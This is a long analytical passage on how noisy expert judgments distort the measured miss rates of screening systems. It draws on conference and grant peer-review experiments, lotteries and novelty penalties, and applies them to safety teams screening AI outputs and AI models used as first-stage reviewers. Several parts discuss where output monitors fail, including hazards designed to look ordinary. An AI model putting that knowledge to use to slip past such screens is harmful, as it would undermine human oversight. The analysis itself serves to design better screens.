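Every miss rate depends on a reference standard, the judgment used to score the screen. This is usually the opinion of one expert or panel, and experts often disagree. For example, in the estimate that AAAI's early rejections lost 5% to 15% of good papers, a good paper is one the conference would have accepted after full review. Other reviewers would have accepted a partly different set, so the conference may have lost papers that only some reviewers wanted.

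### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS has twice measured how often expert reviewers disagree. In 2014 its organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with more papers and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

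| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with opposite decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Correlation of the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In both years, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. The 2014 figure is rough because it is based on few accepted papers, and the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 62%.

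The 23% for 2021 somewhat understates disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers the rate is 26.6%, as Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery*. But for 50 of the papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores, which may have created some disagreement.

Huang also estimated what such an experiment would find at ICLR by fitting a model to 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 and simulating two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years, although submissions grew 24-fold. The true rate is probably a little higher, because the same method gives 21.9% for a conference like NeurIPS 2021, with four reviewers per paper, and the measured rate there was 26.6%.

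Ordinary noise is enough to explain this much disagreement. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov and colleagues (2026) model each committee as a list of noisy scores, with the top papers accepted up to the acceptance rate. If the two lists correlate as the 2014 committees' scores did, they should differ on 48% of accepted papers, and the measured figure was 49.5%. The paper also uses the NeurIPS results in a simulation of whole review systems, which a later section covers.

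### Which papers the committees agreed on

At NeurIPS in 2014, each committee confirmed 82% of the other's rejections but only 51% of its acceptances. Because NeurIPS rejects most papers, committees deciding at random would have confirmed 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances. For both kinds of decision, the real committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. These two fractions are always equal when both committees accept papers at the same rate, so the higher percentage for rejections isn't evidence that weak papers are easier to judge.

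Citations are somewhat better evidence. Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers (0.05), but a weak one (0.22) among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation.

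The committees agreed least about the top papers. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers to highlight with talks, and only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have shared about one paper, and choices that followed the average scores would have shared about seven. When one committee highlighted a paper, the other rejected it in 26 of 54 cases, or 48%, compared with 51% for papers accepted without a highlight. A highlight from one committee therefore hardly improved a paper's chances with the other. Committees pick highlights partly for their broad appeal, so some of this disagreement is a difference in taste.

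Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. In 2013 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research had three separate groups of three reviewers score each of 100 fellowship applications. Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, resampled the nine scores to simulate panels of different sizes. With five reviewers and enough money for 15% of applications, about 60% had almost no chance of success. For the rest, funding depended on which reviewers were drawn, and none was close to certain of it. A first screen that removes only the clearly weak applications therefore relies on the judgment reviewers make most consistently.

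### How many reviewers it takes

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items reviewers score. It also equals the expected correlation between two independent reviewers' scores. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, estimated it from a collection of 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Huang's calculation for NeurIPS 2021 gives 0.26 to 0.32.

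If the reviewers' errors are independent, averaging k reviews raises the reliability from λ to

kλ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)λ).

If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.25, the average of two reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.40, three 0.50 and five 0.63. It takes nine reviewers to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach that level, but they use three to five.

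Snell recommends panels of five because consistency improved only slowly beyond that size. The exact number is not well supported, because Snell compared each simulated panel with the same panel plus one more member, and an extra member always matters less in a larger panel.

Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, reached much larger numbers by asking how many reviewers would pin down an application's average score. Their formula is

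n = (1.96 × σ ÷ L)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores and L is the margin of error at 95% confidence. With σ at 1 on a five-point scale, a margin of one point takes 4 reviewers, a tenth of a point takes 384, and a hundredth takes 38,416. At the time, NIH made some funding decisions on differences of a hundredth of a point.

The value of σ came from undergraduates rating ideas for short films, so the figures are only illustrative. Funders also don't need that much precision, because if two applications really differ by a hundredth of a point, it hardly matters which one gets the money. The calculation is a good reason to disregard such small differences rather than hire hundreds of reviewers to measure them.

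### A perfect screen that seems to fail

Noise in the reference standard can make a good screen look bad. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 outputs are flawed, as in the earlier example, and a perfect screen sends exactly those 200 to expert review. To test the screen, a panel reads all 10,000 outputs. The panel recognises 90% of the flawed outputs and wrongly calls 2% of the sound ones flawed, so it labels 376 outputs as flawed, of which 180 are flawed and 196 are sound. The screen sent only 180 of these 376 to review, so the perfect screen has a measured miss rate of 52%.

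The panel's error rate on sound outputs is low, but sound outputs outnumber flawed ones 49 to 1, so false alarms can still make up a large share of the outputs it flags. That share grows as flawed outputs become rarer.

A simple remedy in this case is to have a second panel read the 196 apparent misses. If its errors are independent of the first panel's, it will confirm only about four, and the measured miss rate will fall to 2%. This method slightly favours the screen, because the second panel would also wrongly clear a tenth of any real misses.

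The same thing happens when the screen and the panel both rank outputs by quality. The next table uses the bell-curve model and a screen that ranks outputs perfectly. The targets are the 1% of outputs that the reviewers score highest.

| Share of outputs the perfect screen keeps | Apparent miss rate, one reviewer (reliability 0.25) | Apparent miss rate, panel (reliability 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 69% |
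| 5% | 64% | 32% |
| 20% | 29% | 5% |

Reviewer disagreement hurts a screen's measured accuracy most when the screen keeps only a few outputs. If a panel as unreliable as the NeurIPS committees judged quality, a perfect screen that keeps 5% of outputs would appear to miss nearly a third of the best ones. Citations are also a noisy measure of quality, which is another reason for caution about the medical editors' record with highly cited papers.

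### Correcting for an unreliable reference

The standard adjustment is called the correction for attenuation. To estimate how well a screen's scores track true quality, divide their correlation with the reference by the square root of the reference's reliability:

corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability of the reference).

Suppose a screen's scores correlate at 0.40 with a panel's average, and two such panels correlate with each other at 0.55. Dividing 0.40 by the square root of 0.55 corrects for disagreement between panels and gives a correlation of 0.54. If the screen keeps 20% of outputs, it will seem to miss 40% of the panel's top 1%, but it misses an estimated 24% of the outputs that are truly in the top 1%.

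The correction assumes that the reference's errors are random and unrelated to the screen's. NIH's triage shows how it can fail when the errors are related. If NIH's final scores were as reliable as those at NeurIPS 2014, correcting their correlation of 0.78 with the preliminary scores would give an impossible 1.05, probably because the same three reviewers influenced both scores. An AI screen trained on reviewers' past ratings could likewise share their mistakes. Correcting its correlation with the reference would then raise a figure that was already too high.

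A reliability figure that comes only from strong applications will be too low for the full range. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that earlier studies found reliabilities from 0.00 to 0.50, several of them for a narrow group such as the top 18%. Using such a figure to correct a screen's results for all applications makes the screen look better than it is.

Measuring reliability within one committee can also overestimate it. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in a typical reviewer's adjusted score was personal to that reviewer, and they regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55. But averaging three such reviewers should have raised the correlation between committees to 0.75. Huang's model also predicted more agreement between committees than NeurIPS found. One plausible explanation is that reviewers of the same paper read each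 other's comments and move closer together. The resulting agreement looks like reliability, but it disappears when a different group reads the paper. The safest estimate of reliability comes from reviewers who have had no contact with each other.

### Errors and differences in values

Averaging helps only with errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. Arbuzov gives the variance of an average of k judgments as

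σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k),

where σ² is the variance of one reviewer's error and ρ is the correlation between reviewers' errors. However large k becomes, the variance never falls below σ² × ρ. If twelve reviewers have similar training and their biases correlate at 0.9, they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent reviewers would. Their independent noise still shrinks to 29% of one person's, so the panel's scores become much more stable but hardly less biased.

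Reviewers may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose half of a field values originality most and the other half rigour. Adding reviewers will produce a steadier score for a daring but sloppy paper, but only as a compromise between the two views. A conference that recruited more reviewers who value rigour would get a different score, just as steady. Someone has to decide how much originality should count. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score such qualities separately and that the programme committee agree on the weights, which at least makes the decision explicit.

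In practice it's hard to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. In the Norwegian data, stable habits such as harshness explained only 3% of the variation in how far reviewers strayed from their colleagues. Most of the variation was specific to an application or to one reviewer's reading of it. That reading could reflect a lasting preference or just a bad day, and the only way to find out would be to have the same person score the same application again. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than others, perhaps because they notice more points to disagree on.

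At NeurIPS 2021, organisers asked the senior members who had handled the disputed papers why the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of the replies, they called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45% they thought their own committee was right, and in 7% the other committee. In some cases, one committee had found a flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

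The result most relevant to safety is that the two committees mostly flagged different papers for ethical review. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with three in common. If both were looking for the same kinds of problems, each missed about six in seven of the papers the other flagged. Or they may have had different ideas of what deserves a flag, and Beygelzimer and colleagues describe reviewers as uncertain about this. An organisation has to define what deserves a flag before it can measure how many hazards its screen misses.

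Reviewers can agree more without making better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They add that if errors are unavoidable, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that no type of paper loses out every time. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models agreed with each other more than human committees do, but this doesn't show that they were right more often.

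### One expert or two

With one more hour of expert time, an organisation can have a second expert check an output that has already been reviewed, or have an expert review a new one. If the experts are looking for flaws, the better choice depends on which output is more likely to contain an undetected flaw.

In the running example, a flagged output has a 32% chance of being flawed. If an expert who recognises 90% of flaws clears it, that chance falls to 4.5%. A second, equally good expert would find a flaw in 4% of the cleared outputs. An expert reading a flagged output for the first time would find a flaw 29% of the time, compared with only 0.4% for an unflagged output. The experts should therefore read every flagged output once, then have a second expert read the cleared ones, and only then start on the unflagged ones, apart from those they read to audit the screen.

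Rereading is more useful than reading unflagged outputs if the second expert catches at least 9% of what the first one missed, though the second may well overlook the same subtle flaws. When two outputs carry the same risk and stakes, the unread one should always be read first. A second reading is worth more only if the output was riskier to begin with or would do more damage.

Real reviewers may leave much more for a second reader to find. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, estimate from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that a long series of reviewers would raise. Only about a third of one committee's points also came up in the other committee's reviews. Many of these points are minor, though, and some are wrong. When a language model checked the concrete criticisms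 against the final versions of the reviewed papers, it classified 18% as clearly refuted, although authors may have fixed some of those problems after the review. A second reviewer would therefore find many new problems but also raise more false ones.

The calculation is different when the goal is to choose the best outputs. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs and experts have time for 1,000 readings, each with a reliability of 0.25. They can read every output once, a random half twice, or a random third three times. The table gives the average quality of the selected outputs, in standard deviations above the mean.

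| Outputs to select | All 1,000, one reading | 500, two readings | 333, three readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.53 | 1.60 |

When only ten places are available, it's better to discard two-thirds of the outputs unread and judge the rest carefully. If each output is read only once, the top ten are mostly those that got a generous reviewer. With 200 places, reading every output once is best. A flexible plan should do better than any of these. The experts would read every output once, drop the clearly weak ones and spend the remaining time on those near the cutoff, which is roughly what AAAI did.

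Some second readings are also needed to calculate the reliability figure used in the correction. It makes sense to have two experts independently review a small random share of outputs, even if they would find more flaws by spending those hours elsewhere.

### Drawing lots among near-equals

If reviewers can't tell two candidates apart, a funder can choose between them at random. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that NIH use peer review to identify the worthwhile proposals and then pick the winners by lottery. They had reanalysed NIH grants with scores in the top 20% and found that the scores predicted later productivity hardly better than chance. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* puts the predictive power of scores for such grants at 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but adds that reviewers may be able to pick out the top 2%. Fang and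 Casadevall also argue that a lottery would reduce bias, because at low funding rates one hostile reviewer can keep a proposal from being funded.

Even a slightly informative score is better than none, so a lottery lowers the expected quality of funded projects. The loss depends on how much of the ranking the lottery covers. Suppose a funder can support 20% of proposals and its panel has a reliability of 0.55. If it funds the top 15% outright and draws lots among the next 10% for the remaining places, the average quality of funded projects, measured above the mean of all proposals, is less than 2% lower than if it had funded the top 20% by score. If it draws all the winners from the top 40%, average quality is about 31% lower.

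The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrow lottery of this kind. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the foundation uses the reviews to estimate each proposal's quality and gives each estimate an uncertainty interval. If there is money for k proposals, the kth-highest estimate becomes a provisional funding line. The foundation funds all proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line and rejects all those whose intervals lie entirely below it. It fills the remaining places through an equal-chance lottery among the proposals whose intervals cross the line.

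Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, object that such rules are still too sensitive to small changes in scores. In data from ICLR, NeurIPS and the Swiss foundation, changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose that the chance rise steadily with the score, from 0 below one threshold to 1 above a higher one. In one of their examples, four candidates for two places have chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. This keeps more of the information in the scores and makes selection depend less on one reviewer's mood.

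Politics has been another obstacle. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, supported Fang and Casadevall but thought agency staff and politicians found lotteries unpalatable. At that time only New Zealand's Health Research Council used them. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed its early applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Goldberg and colleagues now list other funders that use lotteries, including the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Austrian Science Fund. Funders cite, among other reasons, the time panels save when they no longer have to argue over tiny differences. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* still raises the worry that large research groups, which depend on steady money, could suffer badly from an unlucky draw.

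A German foundation for higher education went further and held a lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received 5,792 eligible outlines of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500 at random, invited full proposals from those applicants and funded 152 after peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total cost of people's time at €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone interested had written a full proposal. Women's share of the awards rose from 38% to 47%, but the earlier scheme was first come, first served, so the rise is little evidence of how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

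Applicants were evenly split on whether they preferred the lottery, and only a quarter thought it would lead to better projects. They were probably right to doubt it. A lottery before review is a screen with zero correlation with quality, so this one discarded the best ideas at the same 91% rate as the rest. Assuming the foundation's reviewers were as reliable as those at NeurIPS, the funded projects were on average about half as far above the mean as they would have been if reviewers had read every application. The foundation accepted that loss to save applicants' time.

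A lottery suits funding decisions because the funder has to turn away some good proposals, and if two are about equally promising, it loses little by choosing either. A safety team usually has no quota of outputs to release. If two outputs seem equally likely to be dangerous, it can hold back both, whereas a lottery would release one with its full risk. Doubt about an output near the threshold is also a reason to have an expert look at it, since review is most useful there. When there aren't enough experts, a team can still choose at random which of several equally risky outputs the experts read, which makes the checks harder to predict. But the team still has to decide what to do with the unread outputs, and blocking them is safer if a mistake could do serious damage.

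## Rare outputs that screens tend to misjudge

A miss rate is an average over all targets, so a screen with a low miss rate can still miss the most important targets most often. Suppose an organisation's AI systems produce 50,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are flawed. If released, 980 of the flawed outputs would cost $1,000 each and the other 20, which have severe flaws, would cost $1 million each. Screen A misses 5% of the minor flaws and 60% of the severe ones. Screen B misses 20% of both.

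| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws missed, of 980 | 49 | 196 |
| Severe flaws missed, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Miss rate | 6% | 20% |
| Cost of the missed flaws | $12.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Severity-weighted miss rate | 57% | 20% |

The severity-weighted miss rate is the harm from missed flaws divided by the harm from all flaws. Screen A's ordinary miss rate is a third of screen B's, but it lets through nearly three times as much harm. A test on 200 flawed outputs drawn at random could easily fail to reveal this, because it would include only about four severe ones.

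### Three reasons for missing rare cases

Screens tend to misjudge rare outputs partly because they have too few cases to learn from. In this example, there are 49 minor flaws for every severe one. A classifier that ignored the severe flaws would lose at most 0.04 percentage points of accuracy over all 50,000 outputs, so training for overall accuracy gives them almost no weight. Human screeners have the same problem if they see a severe case only once a year. Collecting more severe cases, or giving them more weight in training, should help.

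Noise is another reason screens reject some of the best outputs. In the bell-curve model, it led the screen to reject more of them when few outputs could pass. But noise isn't biased against the best outputs, and they still pass more often than any others. Letting more outputs pass or adding reviewers would save most of those rejected.

Adding reviewers does not help if they all mark an output down because it is unfamiliar. In the next table, the output is at the edge of the best 1% and the screen keeps the top 20%. Each reviewer's score has a 0.54 correlation with quality, which implies a reliability of 0.29, within the range of the single-reviewer estimates in the previous section. The penalty for unfamiliarity is one standard deviation of a single reviewer's scores.

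| Reviewers whose scores are averaged | Chance of passing, no penalty | Chance of passing, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 24% |
| 5 | 97% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 12% |

Adding reviewers makes a penalised output less likely to pass. A single reviewer sometimes scores one above the cutoff by chance, but averaging several scores reduces that random variation without reducing the penalty.

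### Evidence of a novelty penalty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) estimated a penalty about as large as the one in the table, using data from a US medical school. The researchers helped run a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, which drew 150 short proposals. They recruited 142 evaluators from the faculty and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants did not know who the evaluators were.

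A librarian described every proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then ranked the proposals by novelty, measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposals than for the least novel (standard error 0.64), a difference of about one standard deviation of all scores (2.6). Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth, and among the least novel proposals a little more novelty raised the score.

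The random assignment provides limited support for this result because it determined who read each proposal, not how novel the proposal was. The experiment does establish that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, by about one point across the full range of closeness.

The novelty estimate uses only 689 of the scores, covering about 50 proposals, because the researchers lacked the proposal authors' records for the rest. It also depends on adjustments for topic, the author's record and the format of the proposal. Without adjustments, the gap was 0.25 points, indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that further adjustments generally made the estimate larger. Still, an effect that appears only after adjustment, in about 50 proposals, is less certain than its standard error suggests. The researchers also can't rule out that the novel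 proposals were less promising on average, in which case the evaluators were right to score them lower.

Other research on grants supports this. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a review of 105 studies. The review found that the clearest documented effect of grant peer review is a bias against innovative work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that the European Research Council's selection process penalises high-risk research.

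Journals seem to behave differently. A study of 49 journals in the life and physical sciences found no bias against novel papers, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022). *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* examines 21,406 manuscripts submitted to two life sciences journals and measures novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. At the leading journal, the most novel fifth of manuscripts were 18.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Novelty made no systematic difference to acceptance at the middle-tier journal.

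One plausible explanation is that a manuscript already has results, while reviewers of a proposal must judge an idea that may fail. If so, the penalty is partly for uncertainty, and it should be larger when the screen uses only a plan or a summary. The studies also measure novelty differently, so they may cover different kinds of work.

### Do the best scores find the rarest successes?

If reviewers strongly penalised the ideas that lead to breakthroughs, grants with better scores should not produce more breakthroughs. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this in 2015 on 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, comparing grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar records. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The scores predicted the rarest successes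 somewhat better than they predicted ordinary citations, and Li and Agha thought it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential work.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016), the reanalysis mentioned earlier in the case for lotteries, used the same data. It covered only the 102,740 grants scored in the best 20%, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the grants with the best possible score, a percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

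The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In the reanalysis, grants had 9.6 more citations on average for each percentile point by which their score was better. A grant at the 1st percentile would therefore have about 180 more on average than one at the 20th, which is a large difference given that the median grant had about 128. But among grants with the same score, citations had a standard deviation of about 600, so the score is a poor guide to any single grant. Some of the average difference may also be an artefact, because citations per paper rose over the period while funding became more selective, and Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award.

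Li and Agha also found the steepest relationship between scores and outcomes among the very best scores, and Fang and colleagues found significantly more citations only for scores of 2 or better. Panels apparently recognise a few exceptional proposals but can't usefully rank the next tier.

Neither analysis can rule out a novelty penalty, because both include only funded grants. A proposal that reviewers marked down for being strange would usually be missing from the data. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) has the same limitation. It links tough reviews to more influential papers, but its sample excludes any influential papers that tough reviewers kept out of print.

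### AI reviewers and unfamiliar work

There is little evidence on whether AI reviewers penalise novelty. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) had nine open-weight models score papers, mostly in computer science, and compared the scores with the papers' later outcomes. One outcome was an index of disruptiveness, which is high when later work cites a paper without citing the research that paper built on. Human reviewers and models both tended to give disruptive papers lower scores. The correlation between scores and the index was −0.09 for human reviewers and −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the model with the strongest effect.

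The other measures are harder to interpret. The models' scores rose slightly with both novelty and conventionality, while human scores fell with both. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.60 at picking out the most-cited 1% of papers and human reviewers scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. But the test set left out ordinary papers that people had correctly scored low, which makes the human reviewers look worse than they are. All nine models are also well behind the best current ones.

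AI reviewers judge novelty so differently that there may be no general answer to whether they overrate or underrate it. In *PRISM* (2026), 62% of human reviewers' comments on novelty called the contribution novel, compared with 83% for the AI reviewer SEA and 41% for another, DeepReview. An organisation that uses the same AI reviewer for every output applies the same bias to all of them, whereas human reviewers vary.

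AI advice can also make human screeners stricter. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a health innovation competition. Those who saw recommendations from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra rejected ideas were unusual or would have worked.

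### Stories of rejected Nobel-winning work

Scientists who argue against peer review often cite stories of great discoveries that referees rejected. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) collects such accounts from laureates. Future laureates met resistance from journal editors or referees in 24 cases and from the scientific community in 19. *Highly cited papers previously rejected* (EASE, 2007) summarises a related survey of scientists whose highly cited papers were initially rejected.

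The collections show that expert reviewers sometimes reject work of the highest importance, but not how often. Calculating a miss rate would require a count of all Nobel-class papers, including those that editors accepted readily. More than 500 people had won a science Nobel by 2009, so 24 laureates is under 5% of them, but this is a minimum because many others may never have described their rejections. The collections also omit discoveries that stayed unknown because reviewers rejected them, since nobody wins a prize for those.

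The stories also don't show that the referees judged badly on the information they had. To show that, somebody would have to count the equally strange manuscripts that referees rejected and that turned out to be wrong. Referees were nearly always right to reject strange manuscripts if there were 24,000 of these, but they were rejecting a lot of good work if there were only 50. The study of the 14 most-cited medical papers is better evidence, despite its small numbers, because it started from all the submissions.

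### When a miss is only a delay

Defenders of selective journals can reply that the Nobel-winning work was still published, as were 80% of the manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected. When a journal wrongly rejects a paper that can be submitted elsewhere, the usual result is a delay, which averaged 234 days per rejection in the ecology survey.

The length of the delay depends on whether the next journal makes the same mistake, and if journals all penalize novelty, a good paper may never be published. Suppose every journal independently rejects a good paper 60% of the time. An author who keeps trying will get 1.5 rejections on average and lose about a year, while one who stops after five rejections will fail to publish it 8% of the time. If the paper is unfamiliar and every journal rejects it 90% of the time, the average delay for an author who keeps trying is almost six years,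 and 59% of authors who stop after five rejections will never publish it.

Liang, Mao and Li (2023) examined 778,345 articles in 1,159 journals and found that, even among accepted papers, more novel manuscripts took longer to get from submission to publication. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022), the same researchers' summary, reports that novel papers also received fewer citations in their first year, but that after three and five years the most and the least novel papers both did better than those in between. A count of a screen's misses after only a year will therefore leave out some of the most important ones.

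Grant applicants have fewer places to resubmit rejected work. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research they proposed.

### Second chances for rejected work

Some funders try to rescue unusual proposals with a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers one since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Many proposals would be candidates, since in a Swiss grant competition that Wang cites, 22% of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

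Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. He supposed that the conference had extra places equal to 10% of the papers it accepted each year, and compared ways of filling them. One rule chose rejected papers whose highest score stood far above the second highest, after adjusting for the average. Another chose those with the best average scores. By citations over the next two years, the papers with the best averages ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than those chosen by the first rule (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The papers chosen by the first rule did about as well as papers drawn at random.

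This is good evidence against treating a single high score as a sign of hidden quality, but weaker evidence against real golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket may think harder about where to use it than about an ordinary score. Tickets are also meant to find the occasional breakthrough, and average citations reveal little about whether a rule does that. The short follow-up could also put novel papers at a disadvantage, although the gap was larger in the other citation periods Wang examined. If reviewers all dislike unfamiliar work, the most unusual papers may have no supporter. In the medical school experiment, evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so a search for disagreement would not have found the novel ones.

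Evidence from grants gives some support to going further down the ordinary ranking. Wang found no clear difference in citations per dollar between 165 projects that NIH's heart institute funded with stimulus money below its usual cutoff and 458 projects above it. Staff judgment may also help. Li and Agha found that the roughly 1% of grants NIH funded despite very poor scores did better than expected from those scores.

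### From missed breakthroughs to missed hazards

Severe hazards and breakthroughs are both rare, so a screen has few past cases of either to learn from, and its measured accuracy depends almost entirely on ordinary outputs. In both settings, noise also does more damage when experts have time to review only a few outputs.

The penalty on unfamiliar work applies only partly to safety screening, where it sometimes helps. A screen that compares outputs with known dangers gives a new kind of danger a low score and lets it through. Another type compares outputs with normal ones and flags whatever looks strange. A reviewer who distrusts the unfamiliar is a poor judge of research proposals but may be quite a good safety screen of this second type, though harmless novelties will cause false alarms.

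Suppose the experts behind screen A can read 2,500 outputs in the five weeks, and its flags exactly fill that time. The organisation then has them read the 500 most unusual unflagged outputs in place of a random 500 flagged ones. If the unusual outputs contain 6 of the 12 severe flaws that screen A missed, the experts catch those 6 but miss about 186 minor flaws and between one and two severe ones in the flagged outputs they skip. The ordinary miss rate rises from 6% to 24%, so an organisation that judged its screen by that rate would reject the change. But the severity-weighted rate falls from 57% to 37%, and the change is worthwhile if the unusual outputs contain at least two of the missed severe flaws.

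Looking for unusual outputs won't help a screen catch one that someone has designed to look ordinary. In the bell-curve model, the best work passes most often because its quality raises its score, but the harm an output could do may not show in the output itself. A screen that reads only the code would give the same score to a one-line change whether it went into a test program, where it could be harmless, or a payment system, where it could be disastrous. The screen also needs information about where the output will be used.

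When a screen misses a hazard, the error usually does more than delay its discovery, because no author will submit the hazard again. A second screen before release can still catch it, provided that screen doesn't miss the same kinds of hazard as the first.

A safety team should still follow up a lone alarm, despite Wang's result about lone enthusiasts. Following up an alarm takes only one more reading, whereas a golden ticket uses up a scarce place. If a severe flaw costs $1 million and such an alarm is right once in a thousand times, the extra reading is worth $1,000 on average, as much as reading an output that is certain to contain a minor flaw.

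## AI systems as first-stage reviewers

An AI model can read a whole paper for less than a dollar, so an AI screen doesn't have to skim like a hurried editor. Since 2025, several trials have compared AI screens with human judgments, and AI developers now use such screens to decide which of their own systems' actions a person should review.

### The conference where AI chose what people read

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, asked for papers with an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the conference selected papers. It received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI models then scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers considered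 both the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 of the 79.

| Model | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had refined on past ICLR papers to make the AI scores correlate as closely as possible with human scores. This refinement could not have corrected Gemini's leniency, because adding two points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

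A distance of 2.73 is very large on this scale. If Gemini scored every paper at least as high as the expert did, which is probably close to true, the experts' average was at most 3.27, because the maximum score was 6. Yet these papers needed an average of 4.0 from the models to reach an expert. Selection explains part of the gap, since papers that the models overrated by chance were more likely to pass.

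Gemini's average score was 1.58 points above the other two models' combined average. This raised the three-model average by about half a point, which had the same effect as lowering the cutoff from 4.0 to about 3.5. A paper with scores of 6, 3 and 3 would pass, even though two of the three models put it in the lower half of the scale.

Uniform leniency changes how many papers pass a fixed cutoff but not their order. If the organisers had taken the 79 highest averages, subtracting 1.58 from all of Gemini's scores would not have changed which papers were selected. The order does depend on how widely each model spreads its scores. If one model uses the whole scale and the other two give nearly every paper a 2 or a 3, the first model's scores largely determine the ranking. An organisation can avoid both problems by rescaling each model's scores to the same average and spread before combining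 them.

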